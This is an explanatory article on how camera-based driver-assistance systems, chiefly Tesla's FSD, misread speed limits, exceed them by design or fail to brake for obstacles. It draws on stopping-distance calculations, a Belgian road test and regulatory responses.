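# Failure modes of camera-based driver-assistance systems in speed control and obstacle detection

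## How cameras, software and driver share speed control and braking

Driver-assistance systems do part of the driving while the driver remains responsible for all of it. The simplest hold a set speed or brake in an emergency. The most capable steer, change lanes, stop at traffic lights and follow a route across a city, but their makers still require the driver to watch the road throughout. Most use cameras to detect the road and whatever is on it, and some rely on cameras alone to detect what is ahead. When such a system goes wrong, people usually notice either that the car exceeded the speed limit or that it did not slow down for something in front of it. Either problem can have several causes, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what each function in the car does and of the steps between a camera image and the brakes.

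### The functions, and who watches the road

With adaptive cruise control, the driver sets a cruising speed and a following distance. A sensor at the front of the car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast it is changing, and the system adjusts the car's speed to keep the chosen distance. When the lane clears, the car accelerates back to the set speed. Transport Canada's *Adaptive cruise control* warns drivers that the system may not respond to stopped vehicles and tells them to use it only on highways. A car that has been following traffic smoothly can therefore fail to brake for a stationary vehicle even when every part is working.

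Speed-limit assistance works out the limit for the road. Depending on the car, it shows the driver that limit, sounds a warning when the car exceeds it, or passes it to the cruise control as the target speed.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes by itself when a collision is imminent, whether or not any other assistance is on. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, distinguishes dynamic brake support, which adds force when the driver brakes too gently, from crash imminent braking, which acts when the driver does not brake at all. Tesla's AEB works between about 5 and 200 km/h, according to *Collision Avoidance Assist*, a page of the Model S manual. Tesla promises only that AEB will reduce the severity of an impact, and tells owners never to depend on it to avoid one.

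Level 2 assistance controls steering and speed together. My Car Does What's *Active Driving Assistance*, a page for car buyers, explains the basic version as adaptive cruise control and lane centering running at the same time. The "level" comes from SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation by the role its designers give the driver. In the plainer wording of NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, the six levels come down to this:

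| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, continuously | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed, continuously | Driver |
| 3 | Drives, and asks the driver to take over when it cannot go on | System, with the driver available |
| 4 | Drives without a human driver in limited areas | System |
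| 5 | Drives without a human driver on all roads | System |

SAE excludes automatic emergency braking (AEB) from its levels of driving automation because it acts only momentarily, while NHTSA lists it under Level 0. The driver's duty is the same either way, and it continues even when the driver stops paying attention. Under SAE's definitions, someone who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver but is neglecting that role.

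An automation level defines how the driver and the system divide the work, but doesn't measure how well the system does its share. *Article 39*, Tesla's safety filing for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, classes FSD as Level 2 even though it negotiates roundabouts and city junctions, because the driver has to complete the job of detecting objects and events and responding to them. A Level 2 car can therefore drive into a deer and still fit its classification. According to Safe Autonomy (2021), a blog on the safety of automated vehicles, a Level 2 system "might or might not see some objects", and might or might not respond properly to those it does see.

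FSD will come up often because it supplies most of the public evidence and owners had driven more than 10.5 billion kilometres with it by the time of Tesla's filing. Tesla has called it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe since October 2026 but keeps the old name in America. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reported that Germany had called the old name misleading. Moon (2026), in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe*, noted that Tesla was seeking approval in more countries at the time. In both places, a camera in the cabin checks whether the driver is paying attention.

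### What the car senses with

Cameras record colour and texture, which a car needs to read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. Radar measures distance and speed, even in bad weather. Lidar uses laser pulses to map the surroundings in three dimensions. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the usual engineering argument for combining them, that each sensor compensates for weaknesses in the others.

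Most carmakers pair a camera with radar, and Transport Canada lists "radar cruise control" among the names for adaptive cruise control. Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, adds a forward-facing lidar to the eleven cameras and five radars on its third-generation platform.

Tesla instead removed radar from its cars. According to Motor Authority, it began delivering the Model 3 and Model Y without radar in North America in May 2021, and the Model S and Model X in February 2022. Cars for other markets kept radar for longer. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* recounts that version 9 of the FSD software stopped using radar input in the summer of 2021, which extended the change to cars already on the road. Electrek (2022) noted that Tesla had capped automatic steering at 75 mph on the radarless cars until May 2022. In October 2022, Tesla also began replacing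 the ultrasonic sensors that detected objects at short range with camera software.

FSD now relies on eight cameras to see the road. Tesla argues that enough driving data makes up for the missing sensors at a fraction of the cost, while critics usually object that cameras struggle in glare, fog and darkness. Either way, AEB in a camera-only car uses the same cameras as the system it is supposed to back up, so whatever blinds one is likely to blind the other.

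### From an image to the brakes

Suppose a van has broken down in the lane, 150 m ahead of a car travelling at 110 km/h. In the classical design, the software responds to the van in a fixed order. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this design module by module.

Nebot and Berrio Perez put FSD's camera rate at 36 frames a second, so a car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 85 cm between frames. A perception module searches each frame for vehicles, people, lane markings and signs. For each object it typically returns a box, a label and a confidence score, and the software ignores objects that score below a threshold chosen by engineers. A high threshold causes the software to miss some real obstacles (missed detection), while a low one causes the car to brake for shadows (false braking). Tesla replaced its ultrasonic sensors with an occupancy network,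 which divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates which ones are filled, so the software can treat an object as an obstacle before identifying it.

The software must next estimate the distance to the van, which is difficult because a single image shows only the direction of each object. It has to infer distance from the point where the van's tyres meet the road, from the usual size of a van, or from how the image changes as the car moves. The last cue is weak at long range. An object's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so at 150 m the van's image grows by a little over half a percent per frame, or about a tenth of a pixel if the van is 20 pixels tall. The software therefore needs several consecutive frames to tell a parked van from one driving at 60 km/h, whereas radar measures the closing speed directly.

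A prediction module then estimates how each road user will move over the next few seconds, for example that the van will stay where it is and the car in the next lane will keep coming. A planning module picks a path and a speed, either stopping behind the van or moving over if the gap allows. A control module turns the plan into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. AEB runs alongside these modules and, as Tesla describes it, brakes once a collision appears unavoidable. A working planner would have started slowing the car some time before that.

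Each module in the chain passes on a summary and discards the rest. If perception leaves out the van, the planner treats the lane as empty, and no later module can add the van back. Kapse calls this error propagation and gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and a possible crash. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, find the weakness in the interfaces between modules. Engineers may tune a perception module to detection scores that have little bearing on planning, and the planner may work from delayed or simplified data that has lost part of what the sensors picked up. However, the chain makes faults easier to trace. If the log shows a box around the van at 120 m but no braking command after it, an engineer can start with the planner.

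An end-to-end system uses a single neural network that takes in images and outputs driving actions, with no hand-written rules between stages. Its developers train the whole network together. Tesla moved FSD to this design with version 12 in 2024, replacing thousands of lines of code. In the conference talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Kurek calls this approach "pixels-to-actuation". Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug", but that Tesla's engineers found it very hard to write human values into code.

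Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two phases that are common in this kind of training. In the first, the network learns to predict what human drivers did with the wheel and pedals in recorded traffic. It ends up driving like a competent person in common situations but poorly in rare ones, such as when an animal is on a motorway, because the recordings contain few examples of them. In the second, developers collect or simulate the rare cases and reward the network for keeping safety margins, driving smoothly and not needing a driver's correction. Nebot and Berrio Perez also point out that imitation carries over human habits. These presumably include driving a little over the limit, unless the second phase trains it away.

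Errors are easier to trace in some systems than in others. Kapse stresses that the source of an error in an end-to-end system is often hard to find. Guan and colleagues imply that few modern systems are quite so opaque, since most keep some learned internal structure, such as a map of occupied space or a list of objects. Tesla cautions, however, that the picture of the surroundings on the car's screen may leave out things FSD takes into account. If a crash video shows an empty road on the screen, the network may still have detected the object. Conversely, the screen may show a deer that had no influence on the brakes.

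Some designs combine an end-to-end network with a conventional rule-based stack. Nvidia, which is working with Mercedes-Benz, runs the two side by side and switches to the rules when the network's confidence drops. This should help when the network is uncertain, but it is less clear that it helps when the network fails to detect an obstacle and its confidence stays high.

### From a sign to a speed

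The speed decision follows its own chain, which starts with a camera that reads signs and a map that stores a limit for the road where satellite positioning places the car. Tesla's *Speed Assist*, from an older Model S manual, describes this combination. The resulting detected speed limit may differ from the legal one. An older edition of Tesla's *Model 3 Owner's Manual* explains that the screen may show no limit when the software is uncertain, for example because the last sign was some time ago.

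The driver's settings come next. The Dutch edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the manual page on FSD, has a speed offset, a fixed percentage above the detected limit. With a detected limit L and an offset p, the maximum speed is

v_max = L × (1 + p)

so a detected limit of 100 km/h and an offset of 10% allow 110. A second setting, contextual maximum speed, lets the software move that ceiling according to what the cameras pick up around the car. Tesla asked European authorities for an exemption to let FSD go above the detected limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic.

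The target speed can be lower than the maximum speed. In a modular system, the target is roughly the lowest of several candidates, including the maximum, the speed that keeps the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the speed at which the next bend is comfortable. In FSD, the network chooses the speed within the maximum. Tesla tells drivers that the maximum limits how fast the car goes but does not determine how quickly FSD drives.

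The arrangement is looser in American cars. The US edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, in a copy from May 2026, describes five speed profiles, from Sloth, which stays under the limit, to Mad Max, the fastest. Tesla says the car's speed also depends on navigation data, records from other Teslas, the speed of nearby vehicles and posted limits. The driver has no percentage to cite afterwards, but that may not help much legally, because Tesla holds the driver responsible for the car's speed whether FSD is on or off.

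Software errors and driver settings can add up. If the legal limit is 80 km/h but the car's software uses 100, and the driver has chosen an offset of 10%, the car does 110. The error accounts for 20 km/h of the excess and the driver's choice for 10, but a speed camera records only the car's total speed.

### The distance a car needs to stop

Speed matters to obstacle detection because it fixes how early the software has to recognise something. A car that brakes for a stationary obstacle travels

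d = v·t + v²/(2a)

before it stops, where v is its speed in metres per second, t the delay between recognising the obstacle and braking at full strength, and a the deceleration. The first term is the ground the car covers during the delay. The second is the braking itself, and it grows with the square of the speed.

At 110 km/h, v is 30.6 m/s. With a delay of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the car travels 15.3 m before the brakes act and 58.4 m after, or about 74 m in total. If the software only recognises the obstacle when it is closer than that, the car hits it unless it can steer around it. With the broken-down van at 150 m, the software has 76 m, or about 2.5 seconds and 90 frames, to recognise it. That is plenty if the van is in view and looks like a van, but not much for a dark object just beyond a crest.

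Small changes in the inputs shift the answer a good deal:

- At 121 km/h, a tenth faster, the car needs 87 m.
- On a wet surface that allows only 4 m/s², it needs 132 m at the original 110 km/h.
- If recognition comes at 50 m instead of 74, the car is still doing about 70 km/h when it strikes the obstacle.
- If the driver has to step in and brakes a second later than the software would have, the distance rises to 104 m.

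The formula also explains why Tesla words its promises about AEB so carefully. Tesla says the forward collision warning that precedes AEB monitors up to about 160 m ahead, and AEB works at speeds up to 200 km/h. With the same delay and braking, a car at 200 km/h needs about 220 m to stop. At that speed, AEB can make a crash with a stationary object less severe but doesn't have enough distance to prevent it.

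### Five failures that look like two

A bystander or passenger can see that a car is speeding or failing to brake, but at least five different events inside the car may have caused it.

| Failure | What happened in the car |
|---|---|
| Wrong limit | The sign reading or the map gave a detected limit that is not the legal one, and the car kept to it |
| Limit exceeded by design | The detected limit was right, and an offset, a speed profile or an adjustment to traffic took the car above it |
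| Object not recognised | The cameras delivered a usable image of the obstacle, and the software did not register it |
| Camera unable to see | Glare, fog, darkness or dirt kept the obstacle out of the image, perhaps with no warning to the driver |
| Object sensed but not braked for | The software registered the obstacle, and the car braked too little, too late or not at all |

These failures need different remedies. Correcting the map won't slow a car whose driver has chosen the Mad Max speed profile, and training the software on more pictures of deer won't help it detect one when sun glare obscures the camera's view.

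Speeding and failure to brake also leave different evidence. A speeding case is fairly easy to settle if someone photographed the screen, because the detected limit shown there can be compared with the sign. A failure to brake is harder to settle. The camera recording may show whether the obstacle was visible, but a person studying a paused video will notice things that software processing 36 frames a second did not. Establishing whether the software registered the object requires the car's internal data, which the manufacturer normally holds. If an end-to-end network was driving, even those data may not clearly distinguish an object it failed to recognise from one it recognised and drove into anyway, because no separate module recorded the object (for example, as "van, 120 m") before another determined the response.

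## When the system has the wrong speed limit

When the system detects the wrong speed limit, a car can keep exactly to the number on its screen and still break the legal limit. A detected limit that is too low makes the car hold up the traffic behind it, while one that is too high makes it speed. If the number on the screen looks plausible, the driver has no obvious reason to step in when the car is speeding.

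### How the detected limit goes wrong

Sometimes the camera misses a sign. Tesla's *Intelligent Speed Assist*, a page of the Model Y manual, lists these causes: rain, snow and fog, direct sun or oncoming headlights, a dirty windscreen, a vehicle close in front, and objects that conceal the sign. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 40 m before a sign in under three seconds. If a parked van blocks the view for most of that time, the old limit may stay on the screen until the next sign.

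The camera may also detect the sign but misread it, because a 3 and an 8 look much alike when the sign is only a few pixels tall. In 2020, security researchers showed that a strip of tape on a speed-limit sign could make the camera in some older Teslas read a much higher number. Those cars used an earlier generation of sign-reading hardware, so the result is mostly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, later tested published attacks of this kind on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but overall they succeeded much less often than the academic literature had suggested. Wang and colleagues think one reason is that commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attacker trying to hide a sign has to fool the camera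 for the whole approach.

A sign that the camera reads correctly may apply to another lane or another road. A camera on a motorway can see the 50 sign on an exit ramp. Many European lorries and coaches carry a round sticker on the back that shows their own maximum speed and looks a lot like a road sign. The software has to estimate where each sign stands and which way it faces, and then match it to a lane. It also has to read the small plates under signs, which may restrict the limit to lorries, wet weather or the next 200 m. Software that reads the number but ignores the plate will apply the limit even when it does not cover the car.

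The software must then decide how far the limit applies. In Belgium, an ordinary speed-limit sign applies only up to the next junction, whereas a zone sign covers every street beyond it until another sign ends the zone. If the software treats a zone sign like an ordinary one, it drops the limit at the next junction. Belgium tends to have speed-limit zones instead of individual signs, according to the Benelux team of the map company HERE, which was replying to Tamsyn (2018) in *Zone 30*, a thread on the company's forum. The team also asked Tamsyn to correct the wrong limit in the map himself.

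On some roads, no sign gives the speed limit as a number. According to Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*, the general limit in the region is 30 km/h, with 50 or 70 on certain major roads and 20 in home zones, the residential streets that Belgians call *woonerven*. The Belgian sign for a home zone shows a house and people. The sign for a cycle street, where cyclists have priority and cars may not overtake them, shows a bicycle and a car. Drivers are expected to know the limits that these signs imply. Software needs the rules for each country, and it has to recognise the sign or find the type of street in its map.

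Other limits depend on the time or the weather. French motorways drop from 130 to 110 km/h in rain, and many school zones apply only at certain hours. The car has to read both the number and the condition, then determine whether the condition is met. According to the Model Y manual, Tesla shows a second limit below the first wherever the map lists a conditional one, and the driver judges whether it applies. In a University of Queensland (2026) account of 100 days on the road with FSD, time-restricted limits, including school zones, were among the things that caused trouble.

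Roadworks are difficult for both the map and the camera. The map usually predates them, and the camera has to read temporary signs that crews put up in unusual places, sometimes beside permanent signs left uncovered. Digital signs can also be hard to read because their LEDs switch on and off many times a second, too fast for people to notice, and a short camera exposure can catch the number half dark. Tesla lists digital and temporary signs among the formats its speed assistance may not recognise, and its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* includes construction zones among the places where the driver may have to intervene.

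Finally, an outdated map can override a correct camera reading. Brussels introduced its 30 km/h rule on 1 January 2021, and any map that missed the change would have kept the old limit on many streets. The problem is not limited to Tesla. In *New Zone 30 in Brussels City Center*, another thread on HERE's forum, a participant passes on a question from Jaguar Land Rover's Belgian branch about when the navigation maps would show the new zone.

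It may seem odd to let a map overrule a sign that the camera has just read, but there is a reasonable case for it, because cameras misread signs and maps are usually right. Suppose that only two limits are possible, 30 and 50, and that the map says 50. The software trusts the map 95% of the time and expects the camera to confuse the two numbers 10% of the time. If the camera now reads 30, the probability that the limit is really 50 is

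P(50 | camera reads 30) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.68

so the software keeps 50. If it trusted the map only 80% of the time, the same sum would give 0.31 and the camera would win. These figures are an illustration and not Tesla's own. They show that a sensible-looking rule for combining two sources will discard correct readings wherever the map is worse than the software assumes, and a city that has just changed nearly all its limits is that kind of place.

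### The Johanna.be test in Belgium

The most detailed public evidence of this failure comes from Johanna.be, a Belgian non-profit that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists. It drove a Tesla Model 3 for about 400 km over three days in July 2026 and published the results on 24 September, shortly before a possible EU vote on FSD. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) reports that the car ran FSD version 14.2.2.6, which relies on cameras, in Standard mode. Two settings let FSD deliberately exceed a detected limit, the speed offset and the contextual maximum speed. The testers set the first to zero and switched off the second, so neither could explain any speeding.

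| Type of street | Legal limit | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h zones in Brussels | 30 km/h | 29 segments | Car exceeded the limit on 16 (55%); screen showed a wrong, higher limit on about 90% |
| Home zones | 20 km/h | 12 zones | Car exceeded the limit in 5 (42%) |
| Cycle streets | 30 km/h | 6 streets | Screen showed the correct limit in none; car repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists |

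Carscoops, working from the 36-page report, explains that the testers calculated the test's best-known figure, 44 km/h, by averaging the car's highest speed on each segment where FSD broke the limit. The car therefore reached about 44 km/h at some point on a typical segment where it was speeding, and it may have driven more slowly for the rest. The group's own summary, johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), gives the figure simply as the average speed in these cases, and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones*, also says the car averaged 44 km/h.

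The screen showed a wrong limit on 90% of the 29 segments, or about 26, which leaves about three with the right one. Even if the car sped on all three, at least 13 of the 16 speeding cases (the 55%) happened under a wrong limit. The screen must also have been wrong on at least ten segments where the car never exceeded 30. This can happen because the detected limit only caps FSD's speed, and traffic, parked cars or a tight corner can keep the car slower. Consistent with this, johanna.be reports that the average was even higher where traffic flowed freely.

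A mean peak of 44 km/h is also consistent with FSD using a limit of 50 km/h. If FSD had correctly identified the 30 km/h limit and exceeded it with the offset at zero, that would have been a different and arguably worse fault. The test can't rule this out for every segment, but a wrong limit is enough to explain most of the speeding.

FSD failed most clearly on the cycle streets, although "none of six" refers to the limit shown on the screen. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the report's conclusion that FSD neither recognises nor responds properly to the rules of these streets. The supervising driver had to abort several overtaking manoeuvres. The wrong limit was only part of the problem, because a car that knew the 30 km/h limit might still have tried to pass a cyclist riding at 20 km/h.

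Johanna.be also found that FSD was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists and often yielded to them early, which Landymore's headline omits. This suggests that the cameras detected people well enough on the streets where the system had the wrong limit, so a general failure of vision probably doesn't explain the error.

### Reading 30 and displaying 50

According to johanna.be, the car correctly recognised the 30 sign in many of the 30 km/h zones but then gave the limit as 50. Carscoops adds that the 30 appeared on the screen only briefly.

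For the screen to show 30 at all, the camera must have had a usable view of the sign, and the software must have found the sign in the image and read the number. The 50 came from a later step, when the software decided whether the sign applied to this road, how long it lasted and whether to use it instead of the map's limit. Better cameras or more training pictures of 30 signs would not help in these cases.

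Several faults could turn a correct 30 into a 50, and each would leave a somewhat different trace:

| Possible fault | When the screen would change to 50 |
|---|---|
| Software treats the zone sign as an ordinary sign | At the first junction after the sign |
| Software forgets the sign after a while | After a fixed time or distance, wherever the car is |
| Map overrides the camera | Soon after the sign, and at the same spot on every pass |
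| Software assigns the sign to another road | Soon after the sign, mostly near side streets and parallel roads |

The published findings don't show which of these was the cause. An old map would explain why the wrong number was so often 50. So would software that ends the zone at the first junction and then falls back on 50, the usual limit in Belgian towns outside Brussels. The word "briefly" doesn't rule out either explanation, because junctions in a city may be 100 m apart, and a car at 40 km/h covers that in nine seconds. An engineer could probably find out in an afternoon by driving the same street several times, once with the map data removed, and comparing where the number changes. Tesla could presumably find out sooner from the car's logs.

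Whatever the fault was, displaying 50 without marking it as uncertain was worse than displaying no limit, because a blank would at least have prompted the driver to look for a sign. Tesla's screens can mark a limit as assumed, and some editions of its manuals describe a display that goes blank when the software has low confidence in the limit.

All evidence taken from the screen needs caution because the displayed limit may not be what governs the car's speed. *First-hand Reports*, an Australian driver's log, describes a Tesla Model Y using FSD on the Bruce Highway in Queensland in March 2026. The posted and displayed limits were both 80 km/h, but the car kept returning to about 60 km/h whenever the driver released the accelerator, and the drivers behind lost patience and overtook. Either the software was using a different limit from the one on the screen, or something other than the limit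 was holding the car back. This is only one driver's account, but it is a reason to compare the car's speed with the displayed limit, as Johanna.be did, rather than infer one from the other.

### What 14 km/h changes

The difference between 30 and 44 km/h matters a great deal to someone who steps into the road. If the brakes act after one second and then slow the car at 7 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry street, a car moving at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) travels 8.3 m during the delay and another 5.0 m while braking, for a total of about 13 m.

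At 44 km/h, or 12.2 m/s, the delay alone uses up 12.2 m. Only about 1.1 m of braking is left before the car reaches the point where the slower car stopped, and its speed there is

v = √(12.2² − 2 × 7 × 1.1) ≈ 11.6 m/s

or about 42 km/h. A pedestrian standing just beyond 13 m is untouched in the first case, and in the second is struck at almost the full speed. The faster car needs about 23 m to stop. At the 50 km/h on the screen, it would pass the 13 m mark before the brakes had acted at all.

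The injury is also likely to be far worse. Johanna.be cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h. Since 44 km/h was an average of peak speeds, the comparison applies to the fastest moment of a typical speeding segment, not the whole segment. The car's tendency to slow for pedestrians should also reduce the risk somewhat, because a car that starts to slow before anyone steps out has more room to stop than this calculation allows. That doesn't help when a child runs out from between two parked vans, which is partly why such streets have low limits.

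### How the authorities replied, and how far the test reaches

Johanna.be sent its report on 7 September to the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which had approved FSD in April 2026, and to the Flemish transport ministry, which had then authorised it in Belgium. The group asked both to reconsider their approvals. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a Reuters report, includes both replies.

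Xavier Lesenne, the ministry's spokesperson, described FSD as "a learning system that continuously processes new and additional information" and adapts over time. He said the driver "remains 100% responsible" and must be ready to step in when the system misapplies a rule, and added that data from Tesla pointed to significant potential for preventing accidents. He is right that the driver is legally responsible, but that responsibility is harder to exercise when the screen shows the wrong limit. His point about learning is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Tesla improves its cars through software and map updates. A car that displays 50 in a 30 zone today will probably do so tomorrow, and on every such street with the same fault, until Tesla sends out a correction.

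The RDW said it would consider the report in its monitoring of the system, and that drawing conclusions about a vehicle system requires thoroughly evaluating all the relevant information and context. The report is based on 400 km of driving, while the RDW's own *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and a comparison between FSD test cars in Europe and recent Teslas without FSD.

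Belgium had also tested the system on its own roads before approving it. EVWire, a news site on electric vehicles, reported that the 5,000 km test was designed to map how FSD handles local features, including bicycle streets, the detection of built-up areas, supplementary signs and temporary signals at construction sites. Several of these can cause a wrong limit. The authorities had therefore identified bicycle streets as a difficulty before Johanna.be tried six of them and found the wrong limit on the screen in all six. It would be useful to know what the Belgian test recorded on bicycle streets.

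Tesla did not respond to Reuters. According to a study it released earlier in September, cars with FSD do not speed excessively and match the speed of surrounding traffic. The study contradicts Johanna.be less directly than it seems to. If most drivers on a Brussels street do 44 in a 30 zone, a car that matches their speed breaks the law, and the limit on its screen is still wrong.

The test was small, covering one car and one software version on roads that an advocacy group picked because they matter to the people it represents. Even if the 29 segments had been a random sample of such streets, 16 out of 29 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 38% and 72%. For the home zones, with 5 out of 12, the range is about 19% to 68%. No other make was driven over the same streets, so the results also can't establish whether Tesla's speed-limit recognition is worse than that of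 its competitors.

The segments are also not independent. If a single fault, such as an outdated map of Brussels or a mistaken rule about zones, produced all 26 or so wrong displays, the test found the same fault repeatedly, and the 90% figure is weak evidence about Ghent or Rotterdam. But other Teslas with the same software and map data would then probably show the same wrong limits in Brussels, which makes one car a better sample than it first appears. The group's interest in the outcome matters less for this finding than it might for others, because it published video clips showing the displayed limit beside the road sign, which leaves little to interpretation.

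### Driverless taxis in American school zones

In many American school zones, the lower speed limit applies only at set hours, when lights on the sign flash, or when children are present. Tesla's Model Y manual leaves limits of this kind to the driver. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted limits in active school zones. NHTSA opened the file as defect petition DP26010 on 9 October. The opening document, *ODI Resume* (2026), puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000, all Model Y cars and Cybercabs of the 2026 model year.

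The petition concerns driverless taxis using Tesla's Automated Driving System, not private cars with FSD. The system has to drive without human help, although Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) notes that the service still uses human safety monitors in some instances. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. A private owner who sees two limits on the screen can check the time and slow down, but in a robotaxi the software has to make that judgement, and nobody in the passenger seat can correct a mistake.

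The evidence so far is limited. The petitioner supplied links to three videos on social media, and NHTSA counts four incidents in all, with no crashes or injuries. Video of a robotaxi passing a school too fast also does not show why it happened. The software may have missed the school limit, judged it inactive, or had the right limit and exceeded it. Only the first two would be the failure that Johanna.be found in Brussels, and distinguishing them from the third would require the car's internal data.

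NHTSA has not yet opened a defect investigation into the claim. Federal rules give the agency 120 days to decide on the petition, and Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, calculates that the decision is due by about 21 January 2027. If NHTSA grants the petition, it will open a formal investigation, which can lead to a recall.

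## When the system exceeds a limit it has read correctly

A car can also read the speed limit correctly and still exceed it. For example, the sign and the screen may both show 50 while the car drives at 55. The driver may have set the car to exceed the limit, the software may have raised its maximum speed to suit the traffic, or the neural network may have learned to speed from the human driving it was trained on.

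"Failure" is an awkward word for this, because engineers usually reserve it for a system that departs from its specification. A car that does 55 because its driver chose 10% over a limit of 50 is working as the manual describes. But someone crossing the street had no part in that choice and faces the same danger as from a car that misread the sign. If the driver has chosen a driving style instead of a speed, and the car does 58 in a 50 zone, it is difficult to say whether the software made a mistake.

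### Offsets, profiles and the speed of other cars

The simplest mechanism is a speed offset added to the detected limit. Tesla's *Assisted Steer*, a page from the company's Chinese owner's manual, describes a fixed offset for every road and one that is a percentage of the detected limit. On a 100 km/h road, a fixed 10 km/h offset and a 10% offset are the same. In a 30 km/h zone, the fixed offset still adds 10 km/h, a third of the limit, while the percentage offset adds only 3 km/h. Ford's intelligent cruise control, which uses radar as well as a camera, also lets the driver add a tolerance to the limit it detects.

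Until November 2026, European drivers could set FSD's offset as high as 50%. With the half-second delay and the braking of 8 m/s² assumed earlier for the broken-down van, the settings work out as follows:

| Detected limit | Stopping distance at the limit | With a 10% offset | With a 50% offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 33 km/h, 10 m | 45 km/h, 16 m |
| 50 km/h | 19 m | 55 km/h, 22 m | 75 km/h, 38 m |
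| 100 km/h | 62 m | 110 km/h, 74 m | 150 km/h, 129 m |

At 50% over the limit, the car needs about twice the distance to stop. The setting was only a maximum, and FSD would often have driven more slowly, but it is hard to justify a maximum of 75 on any street with a limit of 50.

In the United States, Tesla removed the driver's numerical speed setting in stages. According to Not Tesla App's *Tesla FSD Beta v12 Adds New Automatic Speed Setting*, version 11.4.7 of the software could already override the maximum speed a driver had set. Version 12 added an optional automatic offset that let the car choose its own speed and keep up with traffic above the limit. Version 14, released in October 2025, replaced the driver's offset with the fixed profiles from Sloth to Mad Max.

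Some owners who don't mind speeding dislike this. A writer at Electrek argued in July 2026 that nobody wants a car doing exactly 50 while everyone else does 60, but missed being able to tell it how far over was acceptable. Previously, a driver comfortable with 10 km/h over entered 10, and the car did that. Magid, in *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, makes a similar complaint after trying every profile except Mad Max on a 2024 Model 3, and worries about danger and speeding tickets in all but two of them. A driver who has asked for 10% over knows that 70 in a 50 zone is wrong and can step in, whereas one who has asked for "Hurry" has to decide on each road how fast is too fast.

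Magid describes Mad Max as a mode that ignores speed limits and reportedly reaches 85 mph while weaving between lanes, and notes that federal regulators are looking into it. NHTSA said in October 2025 that the driver is responsible for obeying traffic law and that it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information, which is a much earlier step than opening a defect investigation. However, a feature that works as intended can still count as a safety defect in America. In 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to remove a function it had deliberately designed to let them roll slowly through stop signs.

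Tesla does not offer the profiles in Europe. Drivers there have the offset and the contextual maximum speed, which Tesla's European filing calls "vision max speed". If the driver switches it on, it changes the maximum speed by an amount that depends on how fast the surrounding drivers are going.

The system may also speed because it imitates human drivers, and no setting controls that imitation. Tesla told European authorities that FSD's network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Trained operators drove about 3.1 million kilometres by hand to teach it European roads. If they followed traffic at 55 in a 50 zone, the network will have learned to do the same, and engineers could not remove the habit by deleting a line of code. They can still cap the speed. With the offset at zero and the contextual function off, the network should stay within the detected limit however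 the operators drove. The habit therefore matters most where the cap is less strict, as with the faster American profiles, or where the contextual function has just raised it.

### The case for keeping up with traffic

Tesla defends its two European speed functions on different grounds. For the offset, InsideEVs reports, Tesla says the driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. This establishes who chose the speed but not whether the speed is safe. For the contextual function, Tesla argues roughly that a car much slower than the traffic around it is more likely to be in a crash, and that the cameras can detect how fast that traffic is moving. A car that matches the traffic is therefore, on Tesla's argument, safer than one that holds to the limit while others pass it.

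There is something to the first premise. Suppose motorway traffic moves at 110 km/h with ten vehicles on each kilometre of one carriageway. A car doing 100 falls behind the stream by 10 km every hour, so about 100 vehicles have to overtake it in that time. A car doing 110 has almost none of these encounters. Each overtaking manoeuvre carries a small risk, and the slow car causes many more of them. (A car doing 120 would pass about 100 vehicles an hour, so by this count it is just as disruptive as the slow one.)

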